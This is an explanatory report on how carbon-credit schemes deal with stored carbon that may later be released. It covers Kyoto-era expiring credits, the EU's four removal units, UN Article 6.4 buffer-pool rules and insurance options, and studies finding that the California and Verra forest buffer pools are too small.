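In mid-2026 the route still had no percentage threshold. The standard leaves the threshold to the rules for each type of project. Those rules are supposed to follow guidance in the panel's tool, but the June draft contained none. IATP, an American institute that studies farm and trade policy, noted that the Supervisory Body had earlier rejected the panel's definition of negligible risk.

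The draft tool covers only projects that reduce the burning of wood, such as those that supply efficient cookstoves. Versions for forestry, geological storage and biochar will follow. *New Rules, Old Questions* (Arias, Kumbar and Yang, 2026) reports that the Supervisory Body approved two methods for crediting cookstoves in October 2026. Cookstove projects may never need the threshold, because their developers do not control the forests where households gather wood, and the panel expects the rules to excuse them from monitoring those forests.

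If the limit is set at 1 percent, the tag would mean roughly what geologists mean by secure storage, at least for the first century. If it is set at 20 percent, a project could lose a fifth of its credited carbon and still meet the definition. Either way, the test covers only 100 years, whereas Allen and colleagues want storage to last for centuries to millennia. A store that leaked steadily at 1 percent per century would lose about 10 percent in 1,000 years, but the test would reveal little about a store that was likely to fail suddenly in year 150.

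PACM's rules on liability for losses are also weaker than the EU directive's. A project's operators must replace the credits if they could have avoided the loss, but UNFCCC's *Options for implementing the provisions in paragraph 62* warns that the secretariat may lack the legal authority or the staff to enforce this requirement in national courts. The panel proposes that operators sign a statement binding them to the rules under local law, which would help only if a government or another party were willing to sue.

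### Credits that expired

Certifiers can avoid the forecast by issuing a different certificate for temporary storage. The United Nations tried this under the Clean Development Mechanism, the carbon market of the 1997 Kyoto Protocol, which let rich countries with binding emission targets buy credits from projects in poorer countries. Credits from planting trees had an expiry date. Developers could choose between two versions, the temporary credit (tCER) and the long-term credit (lCER).

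A tCER expired at the end of the Kyoto commitment period after the one in which the UN issued it. If a country used 100 tCERs from the 2008–2012 period toward its target, it had to replace them with 100 other units before they expired at the end of 2020. It could buy permanent credits, or new tCERs that it would also have to replace later. Auditors visited each forest every five years, and the same forest could supply the new tCERs as long as its trees were standing.

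An lCER lasted until the end of the project's crediting period, which could run up to 60 years, and the five-yearly audits continued throughout. If an audit found that the forest had lost carbon, holders had to replace a corresponding share of their lCERs, and if no audit report arrived, they had to replace all of them. When lCERs expired, holders had to replace them with permanent units.

Both versions kept the accounts accurate without anyone having to predict how long a forest would last, but buyers had to plan for a second purchase at an unknown price. If a permanent credit costs €10 and a buyer expects that price to stay the same, then at a discount rate of 5 percent a year, buying one ten years from now is equivalent to spending €6.14 today. A ten-year credit is therefore worth at most €3.86. If the buyer expects the price of permanent credits to rise by 5 percent a year, the temporary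 credit is worth nothing. Tree planters, meanwhile, had to pay most of their costs at the start.

Forestry made up less than 1 percent of the mechanism's registered projects, and the credits' expiry date was only one reason. The EU barred companies in its emissions trading system, the largest group of buyers, from using forest credits. Countries could use them for at most 1 percent of their base-year emissions each year. Later the price of permanent credits fell below €1, which left almost no room for a cheaper alternative. Buyers disliked the credits on offer, but this evidence cannot show how expiring credits would sell in a market that readily accepted them.

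### The EU's four units

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3012* (2024) brings back expiry dates, this time in a voluntary scheme. It creates four units that must be kept distinct, so buyers can tell from the name what kind of storage a certificate represents.

| Unit | Typical source | Minimum period | Expires? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent carbon removal | Underground storage, carbon chemically bound in products | Several centuries of expected storage | No |
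| Carbon storage in products | Timber in buildings | 35 years of monitoring | Yes |
| Carbon farming sequestration | Forests, farm soils | 5 years of activity | Yes |
| Soil emission reduction | Rewetted peatland, less fertiliser | 5 years of activity | No |

An expiring unit lasts until its monitoring period ends. Unless the operator commits to monitoring for longer, the carbon then counts as released and the registry cancels the unit, even if the trees are healthy. The regulation encourages operators to extend monitoring several times, with the aim of storing carbon for at least several decades.

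Independent auditors return at least every five years. If carbon escapes while a unit is valid, the operator is liable under rules specific to each type of project. Those rules can use a shared reserve of units or prepaid insurance, and they must cover the failure of the reserve or the insurer. For underground storage, the regulation leaves liability to the 2009 directive and the emissions trading system. A permanent unit for carbon stored in deep rock therefore depends on the same handover to the state after about 20 years.

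The EU's expiry rule does not cover soil emission reduction units, even though PACM's standard lists rewetting among the activities that carry a reversal risk. Wet peat keeps its carbon, but it starts to release it again if a later owner drains the land.

In February 2026 the European Commission adopted its first detailed rules for permanent removals. They cover air capture with underground storage, capture from facilities that burn or process biomass, and biochar. Biochar is the most debatable of the three, because no operator can realistically monitor it once farmers have spread it on their fields. A certifier therefore has to judge its durability mainly from the material and how people will use it. PACM's standard suggests similar tests for biochar, including restrictions on uses such as burning.

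Carbon Market Watch objected to putting farm carbon and permanent removals in one framework. The group fears that companies will treat a few years of soil storage as compensation for fossil emissions, whatever the unit is called.

The case for the EU's approach is that the certificate covers only what an auditor can check. A farm unit certifies that the carbon is in the soil now and that someone has promised to monitor it until a stated date. No one needs to forecast fires a century ahead or choose a discount rate, and an operator who disappears loses the certificate by default. Separate units also let governments set separate targets. Under the regulation, the Commission is to assess a target for permanent removals alone, which cheap forest units could not be used to meet.

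Carbon Market Watch's worry still applies after a unit expires. Under the Kyoto rules, a country with a binding target had to replace an expired credit. The EU's regulation cancels the expired unit but does not require the company that bought it to buy another. A company could use a ten-year farm unit to offset a tonne of emissions in 2027 and have no obligation to replace it when it is cancelled in 2037. To close that gap, lawmakers would have to regulate the buyer's claim as well as the certificate, for instance by requiring the company to replace the unit or withdraw the claim.

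## How a buffer pool works and which losses it can cover

Somebody has to replace an expiring credit when it runs out, whereas a buffer pool sets replacements aside in advance. Each project contributes a share of its credits when it receives them, and nobody may sell those credits. When any project in the scheme loses carbon, the registry cancels some of the pooled credits. Crediting standards typically use buffer pools, although Nature4Climate's *Buffer Pools Beyond* (2026) notes that the protection usually covers only a contractual period.

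Each credit in the pool represents a stored tonne that no buyer has claimed. Suppose 100 forests each store 1,000 tonnes and each receive 1,000 credits. Their owners sell 84,000 credits and put 16,000 in the pool. If ten forests burn down, the registry cancels 10,000 credits from the pool to match the tonnes lost. That leaves 84,000 sold credits and 6,000 in the pool, one for each of the 90,000 tonnes still stored. Credits sold from the burned forests remain valid because carbon in other forests now backs them.

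### Measuring the change in storage

PACM's rules of October 2025 show the procedure in detail. At the end of each reporting period, the operator calculates

net change in storage = (store at end − store at start) − (baseline at end − baseline at start)

If the carbon stored in a forest grows from 5,000 to 6,200 tonnes in one period while the baseline grows from 4,000 to 4,200, the net change is 1,200 − 200, or 1,000 tonnes. Under the UNFCCC's standard, a negative net change in any report after the first counts as a reversal. A reversal cannot occur in the first report because the project has not yet received any credits.

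Since the formula subtracts baseline growth, a project can record a reversal while its trees are growing. If the forest gains 150 tonnes in a period when the baseline gains 200, the result is −50. The formula also offsets losses with gains. Suppose the baseline is flat, a fire destroys 100 tonnes in one valley, and trees elsewhere in the project add 300. The project reports a gain of 200 and earns fewer new credits than it would have without the fire, but the pool isn't used to cover the loss. Once crediting ends, the operator no longer subtracts the baseline and instead compares the carbon stored in the forest with the amount stored when crediting ended.

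### What goes into the pool

The operator then subtracts emissions from running the project, such as those from fuel and fertiliser. The remainder is the total number of credits. If the project emitted more than it stored, it carries the deficit forward and receives fewer credits next time. The pool does not cover such deficits, and nobody compensates for any deficit that remains when crediting ends.

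The standard's Equation 8 sets the contribution to the pool:

credits to the pool = Σᵢ max(0, ΔSᵢ) × Fᵢ

Here ΔSᵢ is the net change in one store, such as trees or soil, and Fᵢ is the fraction of that change that the operator must contribute. A store that has lost carbon counts as zero. If trees gain 150 tonnes while soil loses 50, the project earns credits for 100 tonnes, but the operator contributes a fraction of 150.

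For the forest above, assume that F is 16 percent and that running the project emitted 100 tonnes.

| Step | Credits |
|---|---|
| Net change in storage | 1,000 |
| Emissions from running the project | −100 |
| Total issued | 900 |
| To the buffer pool (16% of 1,000) | −160 |
| To a UN fund for adapting to climate change (5% of 900) | −45 |
| Cancelled to benefit the climate overall (at least 2% of 900) | −18 |
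| Left for the operator | 677 |

The UNFCCC's draft risk tool would set F as the share of stored carbon expected to be lost to natural causes over 100 years plus the share expected to be lost to human causes. The draft figures for natural causes are 12.5 percent in sub-Saharan Africa, 26.7 percent in Asia and 32 percent in Latin America. The columns for human causes are still blank.

These figures apply only to cookstove projects, whose contributions the panel expects the registry to cancel immediately. The contribution is therefore a discount, since the project gives up the credits for good, and nobody has to check later whether the forest lost more than the discount allowed. Cookstove projects would also leave nothing in reserve for other projects.

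In *CMW recommendations on CMA further guidance to 6.4SBM* (2024), Carbon Market Watch argued that PACM should exclude projects with excessive risk, however many credits they contribute. The draft proposes no such limit for cookstoves. There is a good argument for a limit where the pool has to cover actual losses. If the risk tool underestimates every project's risk by a quarter, a project rated at 10 percent loses about 13 percent and takes about 3 more credits per 100 tonnes from the pool than it contributed. A project rated at 60 percent loses 80 percent and takes 20 more.

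### What happens after a loss

When an operator reports a possible reversal, the secretariat freezes the project's credits in the registry. The operator measures the loss and, to be cautious, reports the upper end of a 90 percent confidence interval. An independent auditor checks the report. If the Supervisory Body accepts it, the secretariat cancels one credit from the pool for each credited tonne lost. It starts with credits from the same project and then uses credits from other projects.

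The UNFCCC's companion note to the standard gives the example of a carbon store that falls from 30 tonnes to 10 while its baseline stays at 20. The net change is (10 − 30) − (20 − 20), or −20 tonnes. But the project could have earned credits only for the 10 tonnes above the baseline, so the secretariat cancels 10 credits. If the project had contributed 16 percent of its credits to the buffer pool, 1.6 of the 10 would be its own and 8.4 would come from other projects.

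The pool does not compensate for the fall from 20 tonnes to 10, because nobody bought those tonnes. The project earns no credits until the store is back above 20. The extra carbon still enters the air, so the credit accounts can balance even after a fire that released far more carbon than the pool replaced. The rule is defensible for natural disasters, since a fire would probably have burned much of the forest even without the project, but it is harder to defend if the owner cut down the trees.

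The replacement credits also have to be of the right type. PACM issues some credits that a host country has authorised for use toward other countries' targets, and some that it has not. A country that authorises a credit must stop counting the tonne toward its own target, and the accounting step that triggers this is called the first transfer. Schneider and Jörß (2025), in *Options for implementing 'first transfer' for contributions to the Article 6.4 buffer*, compare applying this step to pool credits when a project contributes them, when a reversal occurs, or not at all. The Supervisory Body left the choice open when it adopted the standard. Unless the accounts match, a cancelled credit could replace a lost tonne on paper while its host country still counts the credited tonne toward its own target.

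### Independent losses and shared shocks

Suppose each of the 100 forests has a 10 percent chance of losing all its carbon over the period the pool covers, and that the losses are independent. The expected loss is 10 forests, or 10,000 tonnes. The standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is √(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 3 forests, or 3,000 tonnes. The reserve of 16,000 credits is therefore two standard deviations above the expected loss, and is sufficient about 98 percent of the time.

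The pool needs a margin above the average loss, because a pool of exactly 10,000 credits would fall short about 42 percent of the time. PACM's draft tool sets contributions at a central estimate of the expected loss, with no margin. The lack of a margin does no harm for cookstoves, because the registry would cancel their contributions at once. The panel says it may choose more cautious scenarios for forests.

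Now suppose the forests share a risk, such as a severe regional drought followed by fire. There is a one in ten chance of this shock, which destroys half the forests. If each forest has a 5.6 percent chance of failing when there is no shock, the average loss is still 10 percent, or 10,000 tonnes. But when the shock happens, it destroys 50,000 tonnes. The pool cancels all 16,000 of its credits and is still 34,000 short, because buyers hold 84,000 credits and only 50,000 tonnes are left in the trees.

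Adding more forests does not solve the problem if the same shock can reach them. For n projects of equal size, each with a chance p of total loss, the standard deviation of the share lost is

√( p(1 − p) × [1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ] )

where ρ is the correlation between any two projects' losses. It is 0 if the losses are independent and 1 if the projects always fail together. The table uses p = 10 percent.

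| Number of projects | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.05 | ρ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5% | 11.4% | 15.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 7.3% | 13.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.9% | 6.8% | 13.4% |
| 10,000 | 0.3% | 6.7% | 13.4% |

If losses are independent, having a hundred times as many projects reduces the uncertainty to a tenth. The uncertainty hardly falls after the first hundred projects if losses have a correlation of only 0.05. The shared-shock example has a correlation of about 0.19, so it is close to the last column.

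The scheme could prepare for the shock by holding back 50 percent of credits. Owners could then sell 50 of every 100 credits instead of 84, and would need a 68 percent higher price to earn the same income. Nine times out of ten, most of the reserve would go unused. A cheaper approach is to include forests that are unlikely to burn or dry out together, but a warmer climate can raise the risk in many regions at once. Several research teams have concluded that existing forest pools are too small for the losses they face.

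### Losses that operators choose

The arithmetic so far assumes that losses are accidental, but a forest owner can also cause one by selling the timber. PACM therefore distinguishes avoidable reversals, whose causes the operator can influence, from unavoidable ones.

| Unavoidable | Avoidable |
|---|---|
| Wildfire, drought, pests, storms, earthquakes | Logging, clearing land, or changing management without authorisation in the project plan |
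| War and terrorism | Neglect, mismanagement, or illegal acts by the operator |
| Legal changes that prevent the operator from carrying out its plan to reduce risks | Failure to carry out that plan when the operator could have done so |
| Crimes by outsiders whom the operator has no legal means to stop | Burning timber that the project had stored in buildings |

One event can cause both avoidable and unavoidable losses. A wildfire normally counts as unavoidable, but if it spread because the owner had not thinned the trees as promised, some of the loss would count as avoidable. Losses from causes that the operator left out of its risk assessment count as avoidable unless it can justify an exception, so an operator has little to gain by omitting a risk. A missing report also counts as an avoidable reversal.

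Whether or not a reversal was avoidable, the secretariat cancels credits from the pool once the Supervisory Body has accepted the report, so buyers do not have to wait for the operator to make up the loss. After an unavoidable reversal, the operator owes nothing more. After an avoidable one, the pool's cover is in effect a loan, because the operator must replenish the pool with as many credits as the secretariat cancelled.

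Without that debt, landowners could profit from logging at the pool's expense. Suppose a landowner has sold credits for 1,000 tonnes and could now make $10 a tonne by cutting the trees. If the pool covered the loss, the owner would gain $10,000 and keep the money from the credits. If the owner must instead buy 1,000 replacement credits at $16 each, the owner would lose $6,000 by logging.

This is the usual remedy for moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the loss. It works only if owners expect to pay. At these prices, an owner who cares only about money will log if the chance of having to pay is below about 63 percent. If timber profits rise to $20 a tonne, the owner will log even if payment is certain, though the pool will get its credits back.

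High timber prices also tempt many owners to log at once, so deliberate losses can be as closely correlated as losses from a drought. Past loss rates are a poor guide to deliberate losses because the pool's own rules change how owners behave, but not the chance of lightning.

Bankruptcy is a particular difficulty. IATP criticised an earlier draft under which a declaration of insolvency would have ended an operator's obligations. The adopted standard counts losses that follow from an operator's bankruptcy as avoidable, so the operator is liable for them but may have nothing left to pay with.

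The operator also makes the first judgement about whether a loss was avoidable. An auditor has to verify this judgement, and the Supervisory Body decides, but the operator has a strong interest in calling the loss unavoidable. After a large fire in a neglected forest, the decision could determine whether the operator owes nothing or millions of dollars.

### What insurers will cover

PACM's expert panel examined whether commercial insurance could support or replace the pool in a draft UNFCCC concept note from its June 2026 meeting. According to the note, insurers already offer policies for whole buffer pools. These policies pay after a rare disaster or a series of medium-sized losses, while the pool continues to cover small, frequent losses.

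In the shared-shock example, such a policy would have to supply 34,000 credits one time in ten. That averages 3,400 credits, or 3.4 percent of all those issued, compared with the extra 34 percent that the scheme would otherwise have to hold back. An insurer would charge more than the value of the average payout, but it can spread the risk across policies on ships, buildings and other things that a forest drought does not affect. The panel did not estimate the price, and neither the UN secretariat nor the projects have yet agreed to pay it.

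A cash payout would still have to be spent on replacement credits. After a disaster, the scheme might not have 34,000 spare credits, and their price would probably rise. The panel raises the same concern about buying credits after large losses. A policy that pays out in credits instead of cash moves this risk to the insurer, if the insurer can find them.

Insurance for a single project is much less developed. To replace the buffer pool, a policy would have to cover every credit at risk, both kinds of reversal, and the whole period for which the operator is responsible. For a carbon removal project, that period is up to 45 years of crediting plus the monitoring period afterwards. The panel found no project-level policy that a carbon crediting scheme had approved as a substitute.

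Insurers generally exclude avoidable losses because of moral hazard. In a September 2025 letter to the Supervisory Body, a group of insurance companies wrote that insurance is "best suited to cover unavoidable, catastrophic events". A landowner could therefore insure against fire but not against a decision to log. The panel considered combining a policy for unavoidable losses with a smaller contribution to the pool for avoidable ones. But a loss is classified as avoidable or unavoidable only after it happens, so the insurer and the pool's managers might each decide that the other should pay.

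Another suggestion is to let the buyers of credits hold the insurance. A buyer in London cannot easily cut down trees in Oregon, so covering the buyer against logging creates less moral hazard. The forest's owner would still need a reason not to log. The panel also doubts that the idea could fit PACM's rules, which mostly bind operators, without more work.

Policies are also short, with most lasting a year and some a few years. Insurers often don't guarantee the renewal price and sometimes don't guarantee renewal at all, so an insurer that sees fires becoming more frequent can raise its price or leave. The panel suggests that operators could prove each year that they are still insured, and make up their missed pool contributions if they are not. But a project near the end of its crediting period might owe more credits than it has left to receive, and having to make up decades of missed contributions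 could even persuade the operator to walk away.

Project insurance could also weaken the pool, because the safest projects would probably get the cheapest policies and leave. Suppose half of the 100 forests have a 4 percent chance of failure and half have a 16 percent chance, but all contribute 16 percent of their credits. The average risk is still 10 percent, and if losses are independent, the pool falls short about 2 percent of the time. If the 50 safer forests leave, the pool holds 8,000 credits against an expected loss of 8,000 tonnes. The remaining forests are no riskier than before, but the pool now falls short about 41 percent of the time.

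Economists call this adverse selection. Basing each project's contribution on its own risk would reduce the problem, because safe projects would have less reason to leave and would take less of the reserve with them if they did leave. PACM's draft cookstove figures are averages for regions, countries and provinces, which are too coarse to distinguish a well-managed forest from a neglected one nearby. The panel therefore advises the Supervisory Body to study how any alternative would change the mix of risks in the pool before approving that alternative.

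### Ways to keep the pool solvent

The panel's note discusses several other remedies. PACM already requires a stress test to check whether the pool could survive heavy losses, at least every three years and after any "significant loss event". By mid-2026 the Supervisory Body had not set a procedure for the test, defined a significant loss event, or decided how confident it wanted to be that the pool would be enough.

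The size of the reserve can depend heavily on the confidence level a regulator chooses. In the shared-shock example, a 16 percent reserve is enough about 90 percent of the time. A regulator that wanted 95 percent confidence would need to hold back 50 percent, because only a reserve of that size covers the losses from the shock. Reserves between 16 and 50 percent add almost no benefit. The result also depends on whether the stress test includes the shock. A test that assumed independent losses would give 98 percent confidence in the same 16 percent reserve.

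Even a good stress test only reveals a shortage, and someone still has to supply the missing credits. The panel lists expected future contributions among the assets that a test might count, but they are a weak way to cover a shortage. A new forest that contributes 160 credits also brings 1,000 tonnes that could be lost, so a growing pool can look healthy while its obligations grow faster than its reserve.

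Collecting what operators owe would help replenish the pool. The UN secretariat may be unable to sue operators, so its main means of enforcement is to freeze their credits in the registry, which prevents them from selling those credits until they have replenished the pool. This is a strong incentive for a project that expects to earn more credits, but a weak one for an operator that has already transferred its credits to buyers and stopped earning new ones. The panel also wants operators to sign legal attestations, which would make the debt harder to deny. It expects the attestations to increase compliance but considers it unrealistic to estimate by how much, because courts and laws differ so widely between countries.

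A government could promise to pay when an operator does not. Governments usually outlast companies, and a guarantee that replaced the pool would let projects sell more of their credits. But the project would benefit immediately, while the government would take on a distant obligation that it may not understand and that a later government may be unable or unwilling to honour. The EU directive on geological storage deals with this problem by requiring about 20 years of evidence and an advance payment before the state takes over. The panel's version would have the state accept the risk at the beginning and might require a new decision by the countries in the Paris Agreement.

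Some governments might instead cover the loss through their national climate targets. If a forest burned, the country would report higher emissions and cut emissions elsewhere to compensate. This would work only if the target covered forests, applied to every year, and was strict enough to force extra cuts. Many targets do not meet those conditions. A target for the single year 2035 would not count emissions from a fire in 2032. A country that used the longest permitted reporting delay would also not report the 2032 fire until the end of 2036, after the target period had closed.

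The last proposal is a monetary reserve. Operators would pay a fee instead of contributing credits, and a fund would invest the money. After a reversal, the fund would buy and cancel credits with negligible or no risk of reversal. A drought that damages every forest in a credit pool would leave the money untouched, and replacing the lost storage with permanent storage would end the need for further renewals. The reserve would be a version of the switch from farms to underground storage that Mayer and colleagues modelled, except that operators would pay in advance.

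The difficulty is setting the fee. If a credit has a chance p of reversal in year t, a replacement will cost C dollars, and the fund earns a yearly return g, the fee that covers the average loss is

fee = p × C / (1 + g)^t

Suppose p is 10 percent, permanent storage costs $200 a tonne and the fund earns 3 percent a year. If the loss comes in year 30, the fee is about $8. If it comes in year 5, the fee is about $17, because the money has less time to grow. The fee could therefore exceed the price of a California credit, which was about $16 in late 2021.

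The fund could spend less by buying credits from a project that replaces fossil fuel, which PACM treats as having no reversal risk. That would balance the accounts, but a buyer who paid for carbon removal would end up with an avoided emission. The fund is also exposed to bad investments and rising credit prices, though it is protected from fire. A buffer pool already holds the tonnes, so it does not need to predict what they will cost.

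None of these remedies is clearly sufficient alone. The most convincing combination for a new scheme is probably a credit pool for ordinary losses, insurance for rare losses that hit many projects at once, and contributions that reflect each project's risk. Someone would still have to make operators pay for avoidable losses.

### Conditions for a working pool

A buffer pool can make reversible storage dependable if six conditions hold. Extra reserves can compensate for some weaknesses, such as correlated losses, at a cost, but they do little if owners profit from causing losses or if nobody notices the losses.

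- The scheme needs a common unit, so that it can compare what was lost with what it holds. Carbon markets have the tonne of carbon dioxide, although differences in baselines and national accounting make credits less uniform than the unit suggests.
- The losses must be replaceable. A tonne in Maine does the same for the climate as a tonne in Oregon, but it does not restore the wildlife or the water supply that depended on the Oregon forest.
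- Correlation between losses must be limited. Otherwise, the reserve has to be large enough for the worst shared shock, or an outside insurer has to cover it.
- Most losses must be ones that nobody chose. A pool can absorb an occasional decision to log, but it cannot set a reliable contribution rate if its members decide together when to draw on it.
- Somebody must detect each loss and measure it. The registry cancels credits in response to a report, so an unreported loss leaves the pool looking full and the buyers' claims unsupported.
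- Somebody must be able to make operators replenish the pool after avoidable losses. That requires a debtor with money, a court or registry with power over it, and a party willing to act, possibly decades after the operator sold its last credit.

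## Whether existing buffer pools are large enough

California's forest programme is the best test of whether a buffer pool holds enough credits, because it promises 100 years of storage, publishes its records and has already lost several forests. Within ten years, fire used up more credits than the programme had set aside for a century of fires. According to the most detailed projection so far, the reserve against natural losses is about a sixth of the size it should be.

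### California's reserve for fire

Owners in the programme contribute a separate percentage of their credits for each kind of risk. In *California’s forest carbon offsets buffer pool is severely undercapitalized*, Badgley and colleagues tested these rates by comparing the credits set aside for each risk with the losses it is likely to cause. They covered the 148 forest projects that had received credits by early January 2022.

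| Risk | Share of credits contributed | Held by January 2022 | Estimated losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 2–4% | 6.0 million | 5.7–6.8 million, from fires up to 2021 |
| Disease and insects | 3% | 5.7 million | 4.7–9.1 million, possible from one disease |
| Wind, ice, flood and other natural causes | 3% | 5.7 million | No estimate |
| Bankruptcy, logging and other human causes | 1–9% | 13.6 million | No estimate |

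For fire, the team overlaid maps of burned land on maps of the projects and found six with significant losses. The owners of two had already filed official reports, for fires in 2015 and 2018 that took 1.1 million credits from the pool. The other four burned in 2020 and 2021. Owners have up to 23 months to report a loss, so the team estimated these losses itself. It multiplied the carbon in each forest by the share of trees that had died, as shown on US Forest Service satellite maps, and subtracted the carbon in timber that owners could salvage for lasting products. For two projects without such maps, it used death rates from earlier fires in similar forests.

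The lower estimate uses the lowest death rates consistent with the maps, which are still 75 to 90 percent in the worst-burned areas. It also assumes a lot of salvage and that trees already dead lost no carbon. Even with those assumptions, the fires used 95 percent of the reserve meant to cover 100 years of fire.

The estimate for disease is more speculative. Sudden oak death kills tanoak, a tree of the California and Oregon coast, and all 20 credited projects with substantial tanoak lay within 50 kilometres of a confirmed infection. If half the tanoaks died in the ten projects with cooler climates, the loss would use up 82 percent of the reserve set aside for all diseases and insects. If 80 percent of the credited tanoak died in all 20, the loss would equal 159 percent of that reserve. The team chose these death rates as scenarios and did not estimate how likely each one was.

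Any credit in the pool can cover any unavoidable loss, so a surplus in one row of the table could offset a shortage in another. Badgley and colleagues found no sign of a surplus. The rules do not mention drought as a cause of loss. For bankruptcy, the team cited research suggesting that even companies with the best credit rating have about a 20 percent chance of defaulting within 100 years. Owners contribute at most 9 percent to cover all human causes of loss. That comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because a bankrupt company's trees may survive under a new owner.

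The percentages also make the pool look stronger than it is. Owners contribute a share of their credits, but the pool must cover losses from all the trees on the land, up to the number of credits the project has received. In a sample of 74 projects, owners had received 121 million credits, while their forests held 447.5 million tonnes of carbon dioxide. The owners' contributions came to 16.8 percent of the credits but only 4.5 percent of the carbon in the trees. In an average project in this sample, a fire that destroyed a tenth of the carbon would cancel more than a third of the credits.

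The official loss reports were worse than the estimates. In November 2023, Badgley (2023), in *Nearly a third of California’s forest offset buffer pool has gone up in smoke*, counted nearly 11 million credits lost to fire, out of about 33.5 million that owners had ever contributed. By then the programme had set aside 6.6 million for fire. The Colville project in Washington State lost 5.5 million tonnes, half the total. That equalled the top of the range that Badgley and colleagues had estimated for the combined losses of Colville, Klamath East and the Warm Springs forest, which burned in the Lionshead fire.

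About 22 million credits remained after those losses, so the pool could still cover further losses. Badgley and Cullenward (2022), in *California forest carbon buffer pool update*, nevertheless called it "effectively insolvent". An insurer is insolvent in this sense if the claims it should expect exceed what it holds, even if it still has money. Badgley's count predates the fires that were burning two more credited forests in July 2026.

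### Verra's tropical forests

Verra, the largest carbon registry, operates a much bigger pool for projects worldwide. *Embracing imperfection* (2025) reports that the pool holds more than 70 million tonnes and that projects contribute roughly 10 to 20 percent of the credits they are issued. Only a small part of these contributions covers fire, drought and other natural causes. A 2023 study of 67 Verra projects that earn credits for preventing deforestation found that they contributed an average of 2 percent for all natural risks combined.

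REDD-Monitor's *New research finds that Verra’s buffer pool for REDD projects is way too small* describes a 2025 test of Verra's rates by William Anderegg, a biologist at the University of Utah, and four colleagues. They used data from 125 tropical forest plots in several countries and a model of how forests grow and die to simulate the carbon in the forests. They then added disturbances of varying frequency and severity and calculated how many credits a project would need to contribute to the buffer pool to cover each pattern of loss.

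Verra's contributions were too small in the large majority of scenarios, sometimes by a factor of more than 11. The gap was widest for older forests, which have the most carbon to lose and which anti-deforestation projects usually protect. Anderegg told *New Scientist* that the contribution for natural risks needed to be "at least double, maybe more than double".

Doubling a 2 percent contribution would take only 4 percent of a project's credits, but multiplying it by 11 would take 22 percent. The increase needed depends on how often a given forest will burn or dry out, and the scenarios assume those rates instead of measuring them at Verra's projects. The study is good evidence that Verra's contribution rates are too low for forests that face moderate or frequent disturbance, but it cannot show when the pool will run out.

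### A projection for the next hundred years

Wu, Badgley and colleagues tried to supply the missing rates for the United States in *Forest carbon protocols underestimate climate-driven carbon loss risks* (*Nature*, May 2026). They combined measurements from forest plots with satellite records of past disturbances, and used machine learning to estimate where fire, drought and insects were likely to strike. They then projected the estimates over 100 years, with and without climate change.

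UC Santa Barbara's *Carbon markets underestimate the risks U.S. forests face from climate change* gives the share of the area studied that is likely to suffer at least one reversal in a century. A reversal here means that a forest loses at least 10 percent of its carbon.

| Cause | Without climate change | With climate change |
|---|---|---|
| Wildfire | 10% | 33% |
| Drought | 19% | 21% |
| Insects | 23% | 25% |

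Nearly all the added risk comes from fire. Large parts of Idaho, Southern California, Arizona and New Mexico have at least an 80 percent chance of a fire reversal within the century, while Ohio and New York face little risk. California's rules use the same scale to set owners' buffer pool contributions in all these places.

The team then placed 116 projects from California's programme on the map and calculated the reserve each would need. Tsinghua University, where lead author Chao Wu works, reports that they would need 82.4 million tonnes in total, about 6.2 times their current reserve, which implies that they now hold about 13 million credits. Across the team's calculations, the required reserve ranged from 2.2 to 8.0 times the current one, with an average of 6.3.

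The range reflects different assumptions about future emissions, the severity of disturbances, how much carbon stays in dead trees and salvaged timber, how fast the forest grows back and whether the pool changes over time. The study found the reserve too small in every case, even after allowing for regrowth, through which many forests recover much of their carbon after a fire.

The conclusion also holds if the reserve is counted more generously. All the credits that owners had contributed by November 2023, including those for bankruptcy and those already cancelled, would cover only about 40 percent of the 82.4 million tonnes. Even at the low end of the range, about 29 million tonnes would be needed, more than the roughly 22 million left in the reserve.

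These studies are not fully independent, because some of the same researchers worked on them. Danny Cullenward, an economist and lawyer, worked with Badgley on both the 2022 study of California and the *Nature* study. Wu and Anderegg worked on both the *Nature* study and the one on Verra. An outside team could still find an error in the shared methods. The figure of 11 million credits lost to fire does not depend on those methods, since it comes from the projects' own reports.

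### What the factor means for credits already sold

The factor of six compares the size of the reserve with the losses it should cover over the next century. Most of the carbon behind the credits is still in the trees, so the shortfall does not mean that five out of six credits are worthless.

If the projects lose 82 million tonnes and the reserve covers 13 million, 69 million tonnes have no replacement. The pool insured about 200 million credits in early 2022, so by the end of the century roughly a third of those credits would have no stored carbon behind them. This estimate is rough because the two figures cover slightly different sets of projects, and the fraction would be smaller if the rest of the pool helped cover the losses.

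Nobody could know in advance which credits would be in that third. A buyer whose forest burns is as well protected as any other until the pool runs out. After that, losses are not covered, even if the forest's owner contributed every credit the rules required. The shortage therefore lowers the expected value of every credit in the programme, including those that companies used years ago to meet their obligations.

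The factor covers only fire, drought and insects, so it also leaves out decisions to log, bankruptcies and credits that the programme should never have issued. *Systematic over‐crediting in California's forest carbon offsets program* (2022) estimates that baselines set too low had produced 30 million excess credits, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 20.5 million to 38.6 million. The entire pool held 24.6 million credits in October 2020. Using the pool to correct that error would probably have left nothing for fires.

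### What the regulator and registries have done

According to Badgley, the California Air Resources Board had announced plans to reform the pool by November 2023. In 2026, Wu and colleagues still wrote that the methods for sizing such pools needed revision. The Nature Conservancy, an environmental group that employs one of the study's authors, takes a milder view, writing in its summary of the findings that the regulator is "on the right track" and can refine its rules as the science improves.

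The most detailed defence of California's pool came in 2021 from The Climate Trust, a non-profit that develops carbon projects. *California ARB buffer mitigates current wildfire risk to forest carbon projects* points out that the pool had grown to more than 30 million tonnes, from 143 projects in 23 states, and that this growth had more than covered the losses up to then. The Climate Trust also expected new projects in places with little fire, such as coastal Alaska, to strengthen the pool.

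The Climate Trust's first point was true at the time, but it did not hold for long. Between January 2022 and November 2023, total contributions rose by about 2.5 million credits, while reported fire losses rose by nearly 10 million. New projects in wet places could still help if they contribute more than they are likely to lose. Their owners would then be covering losses from fires in Oregon, which would give them a reason to sell their credits through another programme.

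Verra told *New Scientist* that its contributions were "grounded in a robust science-based risk assessment", and that projects had used few of the 76 million credits in its pool. Low use so far is weak evidence that the pool is large enough, because losses are recorded late. As of January 2022, officially reported losses had used less than 4 percent of the credits in California's pool, although most of the fires that would raise the figure to a third had already happened. A large unused balance is also little evidence that a pool will be large enough for the next 80 years if the climate is becoming more dangerous.

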